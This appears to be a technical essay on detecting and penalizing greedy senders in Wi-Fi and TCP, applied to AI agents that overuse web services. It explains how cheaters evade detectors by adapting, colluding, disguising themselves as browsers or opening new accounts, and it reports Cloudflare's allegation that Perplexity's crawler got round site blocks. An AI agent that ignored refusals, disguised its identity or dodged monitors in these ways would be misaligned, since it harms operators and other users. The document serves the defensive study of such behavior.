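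After a collision, the sender has to wait again, but the receiver has had no chance to assign the length of this wait. Both sides therefore calculate it with a fixed formula from the last assigned number, the sender's identity and the number of attempts so far. A cheater might understate its attempts to hide that it should have waited longer. To check for this, the receiver occasionally ignores a request on purpose. If the sender's next request doesn't carry a higher attempt number, the sender has lied.

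A single deviation still isn't proof, because the sender and receiver may detect different traffic. The receiver therefore adds up the differences between assigned and observed waits over the last five messages and flags the sender if the total exceeds 20 slots. Suppose the five assigned waits total 96 slots. A cheater that skipped half of each wait would fall 48 slots short and be flagged. One that skipped a fifth of each wait would fall about 19 slots short and would not be flagged. In simulations without background traffic, the detection rate rose sharply only when the cheater skipped more than half of each wait.

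Background traffic that some stations could hear and others couldn't led to more false positives. Kyasanur and Vaidya removed these in their test scenarios by having the receiver treat a slot as idle unless it could make out a message or reservation. But this change also made the receiver miss more of the cheaters that adjusted their behaviour to avoid detection.

Raya and colleagues object that this method requires changing the Wi-Fi standard and therefore every device, which they consider unfeasible in practice. Pauses in a sender's traffic can also hide a skipped wait, as in DOMINO's first test.

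The first objection is weaker on the web, where servers can already assign waits. If a model interface sends a Retry-After value of 30 seconds and the agent sends another request after two, the operator can see the breach without any statistics. The breach may still be innocent, because the second request may have left before the refusal arrived, or another agent using the same access key may have sent it without knowing about the refusal.

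The method also depends on an honest receiver. An access point's operator has little reason to cheat, but when ordinary devices talk directly to each other, a receiver could assign short waits to a favoured sender. In *Detecting IEEE 802.11 MAC layer misbehavior in ad hoc networks* (2007), Radosavac, Cárdenas and colleagues have the sender and receiver choose the wait together. The receiver draws a number and sends it in a sealed form that it can't change later. The sender replies with its own number, and the receiver then reveals the first. They combine the two bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If the receiver drew 13 (01101) and the sender drew 24 (11000), the wait is 21 slots (10101). The result is random as long as at least one of them draws at random, and neighbours who overhear the exchange can check that the sender waits.

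### Adding up the evidence

DOMINO collects waits for a fixed period and then decides. Radosavac and colleagues use a sequential test, which weighs the evidence after every wait and stops as soon as there is enough. It needs two probability distributions, f₀ for the waits of an honest station and f₁ for those of a greedy one. The likelihood ratio f₁(x)/f₀(x) measures how much more likely a wait of x slots is from a greedy station than from an honest one. If the waits are independent of one another, the evidence after k waits is the sum of the logarithms of their ratios:

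Sₖ = ln[f₁(x₁)/f₀(x₁)] + … + ln[f₁(xₖ)/f₀(xₖ)].

The test stops and flags the station as greedy if the sum reaches an upper threshold a, and stops and clears it if the sum falls below a lower threshold b. Otherwise, it waits for the next observation. The thresholds depend on the error rates that the operator will accept. If F is the false positive rate and M is the share of greedy stations that the test misses, then approximately

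a = ln[(1 − M)/F] and b = ln[M/(1 − F)].

With both error rates at 5 percent, a is ln 19, or 2.94, and b is −2.94.

In a simple example, each wait counts only as short (0 to 15 slots) or long (16 to 31). An honest station with a window of 32 has a short wait half the time. If a greedy station has one 80 percent of the time, each short wait adds ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 to the sum, and each long wait adds ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92.

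| Wait in slots | 3 | 9 | 22 | 5 | 12 | 0 | 7 | 14 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum so far | 0.47 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.96 | 1.43 | 1.90 | 2.37 | 2.84 | 3.31 |

The test flags the station after the tenth wait. The single long wait cancelled almost all the evidence from the first two waits, because greedy stations produce long waits much less often than honest stations produce short ones.

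The statistician Abraham Wald showed that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. The test also takes few resources to run, since the observer stores only the current sum. Its weakness is that the operator knows how an honest station draws its waits but has to guess f₁, the distribution for a greedy one. A cheater that behaves differently from the guess may take longer to detect or escape detection altogether.

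### Comparing shares

Čagalj and colleagues compare stations' throughput rather than their waits. In their repeated game, each station measures its own throughput and everyone else's over a time window, then flags any station whose throughput exceeds its own by more than a set tolerance. This assumes that all the stations want as much of the channel as they can get. If their needs differ, the method can flag a station as greedy when it simply has more data to send.

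Identical stations get unequal shares over short periods. When Čagalj and colleagues simulated 30 stations with the same window of 30, one station got 1.06 times the throughput of another, enough to be wrongly flagged as a cheater under a 5 percent tolerance. They reduced false positives by raising the tolerance above 10 percent or measuring for at least 15 seconds, but then missed more of the cheaters whose windows were slightly below 30. Cheaters with windows of 20 or less were easy to detect.

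*Real-Time Misbehavior Detection in IEEE 802.11e Based WLANs* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2014) describes a related method, and then proposes a replacement for it. The method keeps a running count for each station. With n stations, the access point adds n − 1 to a station's count for each message it receives from that station and subtracts 1 for each message from another station. The count never goes below zero. If ten stations share equally, the additions and subtractions cancel out on average. If one of them sends 20 percent of the messages, its count grows by an average of 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1 per message the access point receives, so it passes a threshold of 100 after about 100 messages. An honest station's count also fluctuates and will occasionally reach the threshold by chance.

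Later versions of Wi-Fi give priority to some traffic, such as voice calls, so stations no longer have equal shares. The access point can compare a station only with others in the same priority class. Cao and colleagues point out that this comparison can't detect a cheater that is alone in its class, or cheating by all the members of a class in the same way. They instead calculate the share that each class should get under the rules and compare each station's share with that.

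The second gap is serious for AI agents. If a widely used model tends to retry too soon, comparing its agents with each other will not reveal the problem. An operator needs an outside standard, such as the waiting time it announced.

### Comparing an internet sender with TCP

Internet senders don't draw random waits, but they are supposed to slow down when they lose packets. Floyd and Fall (1999), in *Promoting the Use of End-to-End Congestion Control in the Internet*, argue that routers, the machines that pass traffic between networks, should look for senders that don't. They call a flow "not TCP-friendly" if its long-term rate is higher than that of any properly working TCP sender in the same circumstances. The limit is

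T ≤ 1.5 × √(2/3) × B/(R√p),

where T is the rate in bytes per second, B is the packet size in bytes, R is the round-trip time in seconds and p is the fraction of packets lost.

The formula follows from additive increase and multiplicative decrease. Suppose a sender increases its packets in transit by one each round trip, from W/2 to W, then loses one packet and drops back to W/2. Each cycle lasts W/2 round trips and averages 3W/4 packets per round trip, so the sender transmits 3W²/8 packets for every loss. The loss rate p is therefore 8/(3W²), which makes W equal to √(8/(3p)). Substituting this W into the sending rate of 3W/4 packets of B bytes every R seconds gives the limit above, since 1.5 × √(2/3) and ¾ × √(8/3) are both about 1.22.

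With packets of 1,500 bytes, a round trip of 0.1 seconds and a loss rate of 1 percent, the limit is about 184,000 bytes per second. A flow that keeps sending 400,000 bytes per second under those conditions fails the test. If the loss rate rises to 4 percent, the limit halves.

The router can count a flow's packets and losses, but it doesn't normally know the round-trip time. If it assumes a very short one, the limit will be so high that the router misses many greedy senders, but if it assumes a long one, it will flag honest senders whose real round trips are shorter. The formula describes a TCP sender that halves its rate after a loss. CUBIC and the first version of BBR react less strongly, so both can exceed the limit while working as designed.

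Floyd and Fall propose two other tests. A flow is unresponsive if it doesn't slow down when the router drops more of its packets, and it is disproportionate if it uses much more capacity than other flows during congestion. A disproportionate flow may be following every rule, so this test finds heavy users as well as greedy ones.

The test for unresponsive flows is the easiest to apply to AI agents, since it compares each sender with its own earlier behaviour. An operator could check whether an agent sends fewer requests when the service starts refusing more of them. That would work even if agents have very different needs, though an agent whose workload grew at the same time would look greedy.

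### When most agents are honest

Suppose 1,000 agents use a service, 20 of them are greedy, and a test detects 95 percent of greedy agents with a false positive rate of 5 percent. The test flags 19 of the 20 greedy agents and 49 of the 980 honest ones. Only 28 percent of the 68 flagged agents are greedy, so an operator that blocked all of them would mostly be blocking honest agents.

| Greedy agents per 1,000 | False positive rate | Greedy agents flagged | Honest agents flagged | Greedy share of those flagged |
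|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 | 1% | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 19 | 1 | 95% |
| 200 | 5% | 190 | 40 | 83% |

False positives accumulate when an operator repeats the test. DOMINO runs its test every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour. At a false positive rate of 5 percent per test, it would flag an honest, always-active station about 18 times an hour. Radosavac and colleagues therefore evaluate their test at false positive rates between one in a hundred and one in ten billion, which they consider realistic for a working system.

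Lowering the false positive rate F requires observing relatively few additional waits, because the upper threshold of the sequential test grows only with the logarithm of 1/F. In the example with short and long waits, the test needs about 14 waits on average to flag a greedy station when both error rates are 5 percent. Cutting the false positive rate fiftyfold, to 0.1 percent, raises this average to about 33.

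The operator could also test the flagged agents again. If the errors were independent, a second test would flag 18 of the 19 greedy agents and only two or three of the 49 honest ones. But errors often have a lasting cause, so repeating a test can repeat its mistakes. Serrano and colleagues simulated an earlier test by Toledo and Wang on an honest station so close to the access point that its messages sometimes survived collisions. When its messages survived a quarter of collisions, the test flagged the station in 22 percent of one-second periods. When they survived three quarters, it flagged the station in 99.9 percent. A second check should therefore use different evidence, such as whether the agent ignored a stated waiting time.

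### Cheaters that adapt

Radosavac and colleagues point out that a cheater can defeat a detector that looks for a run of short waits by breaking the run just in time. Suppose the detector flags any station that waits fewer than eight slots five times in a row, which an honest station with a window of 32 does about once in 1,000 tries. A cheater that knows this rule could send immediately four times, wait eight slots once, and start again. The detector would never flag it, although its average wait would be 1.6 slots, compared with 15.5 for an honest station.

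DOMINO's comparison of averages would easily detect that cheater. To stay above 90 percent of the honest average, a station would need a window of at least 29, which would let it send only about 10 percent more often. A good test therefore limits greed even when it detects no cheaters, because a cheater has to give up most of its gain to avoid detection.

Raya and colleagues consider other ways to evade DOMINO. A cheater could switch between methods before any one test had enough data, fake collisions so that the access point discards its measurements, or never send two messages in a row. They expect the extra effort to use up much of the gain. They also argue that a cheater doesn't know the thresholds, but concede that it could guess them if administrators keep the default settings.

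Kyasanur and Vaidya simulated a cheater that adapts to the receiver's reactions. It skips slightly more of each wait until the receiver lengthens the cheater's next wait, then halves the share it skips and starts increasing it again. TCP uses the same pattern, additive increase and multiplicative decrease, to find spare capacity. The cheater usually avoided diagnosis but gained little throughput, because the receiver reacted to every deviation, not only to proven cheating.

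Radosavac and colleagues make the limit on undetected greed explicit with a minimax approach, which chooses the test that does best against the worst possible cheater. The operator first decides how large a gain is worth detecting. The worst cheater draws its waits from the distribution that takes longest to detect among those that bring at least that gain, and the operator uses this distribution as f₁ in the sequential test. A cheater that takes at least that gain can't do better by drawing its waits differently, and the operator can't do better with another test.

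The average number of waits needed to detect a cheater is inversely proportional to the average evidence in each wait, so the worst cheater makes its waits look as honest as it can while still getting its gain. The solution is an exponential distribution, in which short waits are the most common and long ones still occur. For a single cheater competing with one honest station, with both error rates at 5 percent, the calculation gives roughly these results:

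| Cheater's average wait, compared with an honest one | Contests the cheater wins | Average number of waits before detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50% shorter | 75% | 6 |
| 20% shorter | 60% | 44 |
| 10% shorter | 55% | 180 |

Halving a cheater's gain makes detection take about four times as long. A modest cheater therefore wins more extra contests before the test flags it, about nine in the last row compared with fewer than two in the first. The approach limits how fast a cheater can gain but not how much it can gain in total, and by design, it does not flag the smallest cheats.

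A cheater that knows the test can also cheat until shortly before it expects detection, then behave well or move elsewhere. Radosavac and colleagues accept this but argue that fast detection at least forces the cheater to stop or move often. Moving takes some effort for a radio user, but much less for an AI agent whose principal can open a new account in seconds.

### Colluding pairs

Agents that cheat together are harder to detect than agents that cheat alone. The jointly chosen wait fails if the sender and receiver agree to pick zero every time. Kyasanur and Vaidya suggest that nearby stations monitor the waits a receiver assigns and check whether it reacts when a sender deviates from them. These observers could be neighbouring access points, whose operators have no reason to lie. If they are ordinary users, the system also needs protection against false reports.

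Two senders can also collude. Radosavac and colleagues simulated pairs that coordinated their waits to keep a third station off the channel, while the detector watched one station at a time. The detector took up to twice as long to catch a fairly aggressive pair as to catch a single cheater, and up to three times as long to catch a more cautious pair.

Two colluding stations can gain an advantage because only the shorter of their two waits matters in each contest. Suppose one draws a wait x at random from 0 to 31 slots and the other waits 31 − x slots. Each station is equally likely to wait any length in that range, as an honest station would be, so no test of a single station can find anything wrong. But the shorter wait averages 7.5 slots, compared with about 10.2 for two honest stations, and the two colluding stations never collide with each other. In a simplified contest with one honest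 station, its chance of going first falls from about a third to about a quarter.

An observer that compared the two stations would notice at once that their waits always add up to 31, but it would have to know which two to compare. A service with 1,000 agents has 499,500 possible pairs, and a test with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent would wrongly flag about 500 of them. If the operator knew which agents worked for the same principal, it could add up their use and have far fewer combinations to check.

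## Tracing overuse to the AI agent responsible

The operator of a Wi-Fi access point knows which station sent each message and how an honest station chooses its random waiting times. The operator of a website or model interface often doesn't know which agent sent a request or how an honest agent would behave. Each request comes from an account, an access key or an internet address, any of which can represent one agent, a thousand agents, or a mixture of agents and people.

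One principal can run fifty sessions that look like fifty customers, so the operator never sees that principal's total usage. Many agents can also share one access key, and the operator then blames all of them for one agent's overuse.

Intermediaries make tracing harder. Suppose a person asks an assistant to compare prices, and the assistant starts five sub-agents, which open web pages through a company that rents out browsers in the cloud. A shop's server logs five visitors at the rental company's addresses, along with visitors sent by that company's other customers. TollBit (2025), which sells publishers tools for managing AI traffic, reports that websites can't distinguish such visitors from ordinary people because the visitors typically present themselves as a standard browser. Other agents work from the user's own computer, as the one in Perplexity's Comet browser appears to, according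 to Digiday. The address then leads to the user but doesn't reveal that an agent was at work.

Internet addresses don't reliably identify users, even when no agents are involved. Many internet providers have too few addresses, so hundreds or thousands of customers share each one. Giotsas and Fayed, in *One IP address, many users*, studied the effect at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare's customers applied rate limits to shared addresses three times as often as to others. Yet the median share of automated requests was almost the same (4.8 percent for shared addresses and 4.7 percent for the rest), and the mean was lower for shared addresses (7 percent against 13.1). Shared addresses were probably limited more often because they combine many people's requests. If 500 households share an address and each makes one request every four minutes,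 a website receives 125 requests a minute, enough to exceed a limit of 100. Much of Africa and of Central and Southeast Asia relies on shared addresses, so these mistakes mainly affect people there.

Operators also do not know how long an honest agent would wait, because no web standard sets how often an agent may check a queue or how long it should wait after a refusal without a retry time. One program may wait a second and double the wait after each failure, while another always waits five seconds. Both are reasonable, so an operator has no single distribution of honest waiting times to compare them with and has to announce its own rule before it can measure violations.

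### Innocent causes of suspicious traces

An operator can still observe how soon a client retries after a 429 reply, how often it polls (asks whether something has changed), how many sessions it runs at once, and whether it reserves machines and leaves them idle. Each of these behaviors can have an innocent cause.

| What the operator observes | Greedy cause | Innocent causes | Useful further evidence |
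|---|---|---|---|
| A retry before the announced wait is over | The agent ignores the refusal | The request had already left, or another agent on the same key never saw the refusal | Whether the same session keeps retrying early |
| Very frequent polling | The agent wants to be next in line for a free place | The service offers no notification, or a forgotten script is still running | Whether polling speeds up when places are scarce |
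| Many parallel sessions | A principal is evading a limit per session | A team shares one account, or the task splits naturally into parts | Who the principal is and how much it uses in total |
| An idle reservation | The agent is keeping a place from others | The agent crashed, or is waiting for a person's approval | Whether the agent renews the reservation without using it |

The operator often cannot see the evidence in the last column. A website's operator can see that a reservation is idle, but usually only the principal can see that the agent is waiting for somebody to approve a purchase. Asking the principal before imposing a penalty is therefore sensible, if the operator knows whom to ask.

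### Twenty sessions on one account

*I blamed the agents for my rate limit* (Cockayne, 2026) describes how easily even a principal can blame the wrong agent. Cockayne, a software developer, had more than twenty agent sessions working through a single account on GitLab, a code-hosting service, all using Cockayne's personal access token. In October 2026, soon after GitLab tightened the limits on its free plan, the account began to receive 429 replies. Cockayne suspected the agents and started giving each agent role its own account.

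The next morning the limit tripped again, although the sessions had been idle all night. Cockayne asked the agent that coordinates the others to investigate. Every ten seconds, the agent checked GitLab's replies for the number of requests counted against the user in the current period. It also watched the connections of the server running the sessions. On Cockayne's Mac, another session recorded every second which programs were contacting GitLab.

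The server's only requests were the investigator's own, which used about 6 percent of the allowance of 100 a minute. The machines that run automated tests contacted GitLab constantly, but they used separate tokens and did not raise the counter. Then the counter rose by 69 requests within ten seconds, to 78. About eight minutes later, a second burst took it from 94 to 130, past the limit, and GitLab sent another 429 reply. Both times, Cockayne had been opening several proposed code changes for review in quick succession. Loading each one takes an estimated 25 to 35 requests, so opening three can use up a minute's allowance.

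The trace shows only that the agents weren't responsible that morning. It can't show what used up the allowance the previous afternoon, when the sessions were working and Cockayne may have been reviewing pages too, because nobody had recorded the two kinds of traffic separately. Cockayne kept the plan for separate accounts, mainly because twenty sessions sharing one identity had been "a mess for attribution".

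GitLab's counter attributed the overuse to the right customer, so a limit meant to be fair between customers worked as intended. But it couldn't show which of that customer's programs was responsible. Cockayne could find out only by watching the machines at the other end, which an outside operator can't do.

### Signed requests

Websites have long identified automated visitors by the user-agent string, a line in each request that names the program, but any program can copy another's string. Internet addresses are harder to fake, but cloud companies rent the same ones to many customers.

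The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Web Bot Auth that is developing a replacement. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the group's draft protocol, which was not yet a standard in September 2026. The company behind an agent creates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key, and publishes the public one at a web address. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes that web address. The website fetches the public key, stores it for later requests, and checks the signature. It can then count, limit or block requests by web address, much as it now does by internet address. The company can replace its keys without losing its identity, because the web address stays the same.

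A valid signature proves that somebody holding the private key signed the covered parts of the message. It doesn't prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. It may not even prove that the agent sent this request. The minimum signature covers the name of the website but not the page, so anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it for other pages on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, but until then a thief could send many requests in an honest agent's name. An agent can reduce the risk by also signing the page address, and a website can demand a new signature if it sees the same one too often.

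Signing works for clients that want websites to recognise them. The protocol is not designed to stop a company from abandoning one web address and starting again at another. Meunier and Major also insist that a missing signature is not evidence of anything, since most web requests have none.

The identity is usually too broad to show which agent overused a service. If an AI platform with a million users signs all their agents' requests with one key, a website learns which platform to complain to but not which user's agent caused the overload. The platform could give each agent its own key, as the draft advises when a developer wants to tell agents apart. A request may also carry several signatures, so an intermediary can add its own to the agent's. That would preserve part of the chain from sub-agent to website, though the extra signature doesn't show that anyone delegated the task.

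A companion proposal addresses the missing waiting rule. IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026) describes a file in which an agent's operator publishes its identity, purpose, keys and expected request rate. A website could compare actual use with the declared rate to identify agents that exceed it. However, the operator chooses that rate, so an agent that stays below it may still be taking too much.

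### Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity, a company whose AI system answers questions from web pages, of disguising its crawlers. Customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their sites after they had blocked it. Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe Cloudflare's test in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and added a robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors which pages to avoid. The file barred them from every page. Cloudflare also blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers. Perplexity still gave detailed answers when asked about the sites' contents.

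Corral and colleagues reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests followed from a crawler posing as the Chrome browser on a Mac, using changing IP addresses and networks outside Perplexity's published range. Across Cloudflare's network, they counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from the declared crawler and 3 to 6 million from the disguised one. In the same test, OpenAI's ChatGPT stopped after reading the robots.txt file, and also when it met a block page. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic.

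Perplexity denied the accusation. A spokesperson called the report a "sales pitch" and said the bot "isn't even ours", according to ITPro's *Perplexity hits back at Cloudflare amid claims of website 'stealth crawling'*. According to iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*, Perplexity later said that Cloudflare had mistaken up to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, which provides cloud browsers for AI agents, for Perplexity's own. Perplexity also argued that an assistant fetching a page to answer a user's question is not a crawler, and that Cloudflare's systems could not tell helpful assistants from real threats. The iTnews article notes that Cloudflare has a commercial interest in selling bot management. Perplexity did use BrowserBase, according to TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*.

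The evidence from the test domains is stronger than the evidence for the daily totals. Hardly anyone else had reason to visit the new sites, and Perplexity gave answers about them that required reading them. The BrowserBase explanation doesn't account for this, since a contractor fetching pages for Perplexity is still acting on its behalf. The daily totals depend on Cloudflare's fingerprinting, which used machine learning and network signals to recognise the disguised program. If other customers of the same cloud browsers left the same fingerprint, Cloudflare could have attributed their requests to Perplexity too.

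Signed requests would not have resolved the disagreement, because Perplexity could have used signatures to prove that some requests were its own, but not that the unsigned ones came from someone else.

The companies also disagreed about whether robots.txt applies when a user has asked for the page. To call such a visit a breach, an operator has to establish both who sent the request and whether the rule covers it. The dispute was mainly about permission to read pages, not about capacity, but an operator tracing an overload would face the same two problems.

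Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over the Comet assistant, which shops on Amazon for its users. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity had declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. In August 2026 a US appeals court held that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions and never contact Amazon directly.

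The decision lifted a preliminary injunction and concerned only federal and Californian anti-hacking laws. It did not resolve claims based on a website's terms of service, and the court noted that the result might differ for an agent that is more autonomous or contacts the website's servers more directly. The route a request takes can therefore affect who is legally responsible for it, even if the user's instruction and the load on the website are the same.

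### Inspecting an agent's code before it runs

A developer can avoid some of these problems by finding greedy behaviour before any overuse occurs. In the simulations by Willis and colleagues, the models wrote their strategies as code, so a program could test them. In each round an agent either cooperates or acts selfishly, and it sees only how many others cooperated. With three other agents, there are four possible counts per round. Testing the first seven decisions against every possible history therefore requires 1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁶ = 5,461 histories. Willis and colleagues ran every strategy 30 times on each history, because some strategies use random numbers.

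Such complete tests quickly become impractical, because covering the full 20-round games would take about 367 billion histories, and a real agent's code also reacts to delays, error messages and the contents of replies. Testing one rule is much easier. A developer can connect the code to a dummy server that refuses every request with an instruction to wait 30 seconds, then record when the next request arrives. Running twenty copies at once would also show whether they share information about refusals.

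The test applies only to the code that the developer tested. An agent that writes a new retry loop during a task is no longer following the inspected strategy. Inspection therefore suits agents that must send all their requests through one program that they cannot change or bypass. Inspection also can't predict how many copies of an agent a principal will start.

A website would need proof that a visiting agent is running the inspected code. Some computers have hardware that can certify which software is running, and Google proposed using it on the web but abandoned the plan in 2023. Mozilla's proposal *PACT* (2026) rejects this approach because hardware makers would decide which systems count as trustworthy, and websites could shut out unapproved browsers.

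### The privacy cost of finding the principal

A company that sells access to a model already knows which account sent each request, so tracing overuse to a principal reveals little new. Operators of open websites usually don't know who their visitors are. If every agent carried a permanent identifier for its principal, these operators could combine their records and learn what that person had read, bought and asked about. Agents would make these records more revealing, because people delegate tasks to them that might otherwise have left no trace online.

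Meunier and Major therefore advise against signing keys that belong to individuals. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) also describes the opposite danger, that a website able to identify only the platform may block all of that platform's users because of one attacker. But it argues that extending signed requests to individual users would create "an unacceptable privacy risk".

Anonymous credentials can limit each user without identifying anyone. With an existing protocol called Privacy Pass, an AI platform could let each logged-in user obtain, say, 100 tokens an hour. To get a token, the user's software picks a random number and disguises it. An issuer signs the disguised number, and the software removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. A website accepts the token if the signature is valid and nobody has used the number before. Neither the website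 nor the issuer can tell which user received it. However, nobody can cancel a token after it is issued, so a user caught misbehaving can still use the rest of theirs.

A newer design, Anonymous Credit Tokens, puts a hidden counter in the credential. At each request, the website checks that the counter is high enough, raises or lowers it, and returns an updated credential without learning the counter's value. This lets a website reduce an agent's access after bad behaviour. The agent has to wait for the updated credential before its next request, which slows agents that work in parallel. A related design allows parallel requests up to a fixed number.

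PACT would build on these tools. A company the user already deals with, such as a subscription service, vouches that the user has something scarce, and a website exchanges this endorsement for a credential with a limit. An agent could carry its user's credential, or the agent's operator could vouch for it. Mozilla wants the website to learn only whether the visitor is below the limit. Since the website can't see who vouched for a newcomer, it must give all newcomers the same initial access, based on the least reliable company it trusts.

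This privacy removes much of the evidence an investigator would use. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a similar scheme for automated clients and list its limitations. A website can limit each credential but can't audit a particular agent's behaviour or blocklist it. Agents can pool their allowances if they use different sites, and a principal can collect several credentials if registration is cheap. An operator that only needs to cap use may accept these limitations, but one that suspects fifty agents of working for the same principal couldn't use the credentials to check.

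## Penalties that make yielding the better choice

An operator that has traced a breach to an agent or its principal can impose a penalty, such as a longer wait, a lower rate limit or a fine. The penalty deters a greedy agent if the penalty's size, multiplied by the chance of detection, exceeds what the agent gains from the breach. For example, if an agent saves ten minutes by ignoring a refusal and the operator detects one in four such breaches, a wait imposed as a penalty must be longer than 40 minutes to deter the agent.

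In theory, an operator could save money by checking less often and punishing more harshly. Detecting one breach in 400 and suspending the agent for three days would deter it as well as detecting one in four and suspending it for 43 minutes. But a harsher penalty does more damage when the operator punishes the wrong agent, and it gives a guilty agent more reason to open a new account.

An operator that cares only about the harm to other users could set the penalty at that harm divided by the chance of detection. An agent would then gain from breaking the rule only if the breach benefited the agent more than it harmed other users, which might be true of a hospital's agent with an urgent scan. To set this penalty, the operator has to know the harm, which is hard to measure.

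### What false positives cost

Honest agents also pay penalties if the operator's test makes mistakes. Let G be the gain from a breach, F the penalty, p the share of breaches that the operator detects and q the false positive rate. A greedy agent can expect G − pF, and an honest one can expect to lose qF. Yielding is the better choice if

(p − q)F > G.

A false positive weakens deterrence as much as a missed breach does, because it reduces the benefit of obeying the rule. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) describe this as an implication of the standard economic theory of law enforcement, where the two errors are convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty.

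| Breaches detected | False positive rate | Smallest penalty that deters, as a multiple of the gain | Expected cost to an honest agent, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 1.05 | 0.001 |
| 95% | 5% | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| 25% | 5% | 5 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 5% | 20 | 1 |

With the poor test in the last row, an honest agent loses as much to mistaken penalties as a greedy one would gain from an unpunished breach. If the test flagged honest and greedy agents equally often, no penalty would deter anyone.

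When a penalty deters every breach, it falls only on honest agents that the test flags by mistake. Suppose all 1,000 agents on a service yield, a breach would save ten minutes, and the test has the error rates in the second row. Each round of tests still flags about 50 agents, and each loses about 11 minutes, for a total of more than nine hours. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1 percent reduces the total to about 11 minutes.

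### Ten stations that meet again

Wi-Fi stations that share a channel for a while can deter greed by retaliating, without an operator. Suppose the ten stations from before all keep a contention window of 31, so that each gets a message through in 3.5% of slots. One of them could seize the channel by cutting its window to 1, which would raise its success rate to 56%. If the others then did the same, every transmission would collide and all ten would get nothing. Seizing the channel is the better choice in a one-shot game, but in a repeated game that depends on how much weight a station gives to its future success rate.

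Suppose a station values a success in the next slot at δ times a success in this one. This discount factor, between 0 and 1, can stand for impatience or for the chance that the station will still be there. A station that always yields can expect

0.035 × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 0.035/(1 − δ).

If the others retaliate after one slot, a station that seizes the channel gets 0.56 once and nothing afterwards. Yielding is at least as good if 0.035/(1 − δ) ≥ 0.56, which means δ ≥ 15/16, or 0.9375.

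If the others need T slots to detect the seizure, the greedy station gets 0.56 × (1 − δᵀ)/(1 − δ), and the condition becomes δᵀ ≥ 15/16. With T = 100, the discount factor has to be at least about 0.9994. A station at that threshold expects to stay for about 1,550 slots, compared with 16 for a station at the threshold of 0.9375.

When shares are measured in time instead of slots, and a transmission lasts fifty times as long as an empty slot, seizing the channel raises a station's share from 7.2 to 56 percent. Yielding is then the better choice if the station expects to stay at least about seven times as long as detection takes, or a little over a minute if detection takes ten seconds. Retaliation would not deter an AI agent that needs a busy service for twenty seconds and never comes back.

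The derivation assumes perfect detection and permanent retaliation. If detection is imperfect, a false alarm can trigger permanent retaliation even when every station yields. If this happens after 1,000 slots on average, a station that yields gets about 35 messages through before the retaliation starts. A station that seizes the channel gets more than 50 through in the 100 slots before the others react, so even a perfectly patient station would do better to seize it.

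Retaliation can also be temporary. A station that seizes the channel for 100 slots gains about 52 messages and then loses 0.035 messages in each slot of retaliation, so 1,500 slots of retaliation are enough to cancel the gain if the station is patient. The other nine stations also get nothing during those slots, which is a good reason to look for a penalty that falls mainly on the cheater.

### Longer waits for Wi-Fi cheaters

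In Kyasanur and Vaidya's scheme, the receiver assigns each sender a number of slots to wait and penalizes a short wait by lengthening the next one. If a sender waits less than 90 percent of the assigned time, the receiver adds the shortfall below that level, plus an extra penalty, to the sender's next random wait. For example, a sender that waits 8 slots instead of 20 is 10 short of the required 18, so its next wait is at least 10 slots longer than it would have been.

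The penalty includes an extra amount because analysis and simulations showed that the shortfall alone was too small. Suppose an honest sender waits 15.5 slots on average, and a cheater skips half of every wait. If the penalty were only the shortfall, the cheater's assigned waits would settle at an average of 15.5/0.6, or about 26 slots. It would serve about 13 of them, still less than an honest sender's wait. A cheater that skipped 90 percent would wait fewer than eight slots.

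Kyasanur and Vaidya simulated eight senders with one cheater. Under ordinary Wi-Fi rules, a cheater that drew its waits from a quarter of the usual range cut the other seven senders' throughput by as much as half. With the penalty, the cheater got no more than its fair share unless it skipped nearly all of each wait. Such a cheater also skips the penalty, but its waits fall so far short that the receiver can easily identify it and refuse its messages.

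The receiver penalizes every apparent shortfall in waiting, so it sometimes penalizes honest senders too. In simulated networks of up to 64 honest senders, average throughput was about the same with penalties as without them, but it was shared slightly less equally when background traffic made some senders appear to cut their waits short. Kyasanur and Vaidya prefer imposing longer waits to discarding a suspect's messages, because lost messages can make an honest TCP sender slow down drastically.

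### Cutting a cheater down to the others' throughput

Čagalj and colleagues choose a penalty that leaves a cheater with exactly as much throughput as the station that punishes it. They prove that the cheater then does best by sending as often as the punisher. Up to that rate, the cheater is not penalized, and its throughput rises the more often it sends. Beyond that rate, the penalty reduces its throughput to the punisher's, which falls as the cheater sends more and leaves less of the channel free.

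The same ten stations illustrate the proof. Nine keep a window of 31 and the tenth chooses its own:

| Tenth station's window | Its chance of success per slot | Each other station's chance | Left to the tenth after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.017 | 0.036 | 0.017 |
| 31 | 0.035 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| 15 | 0.070 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
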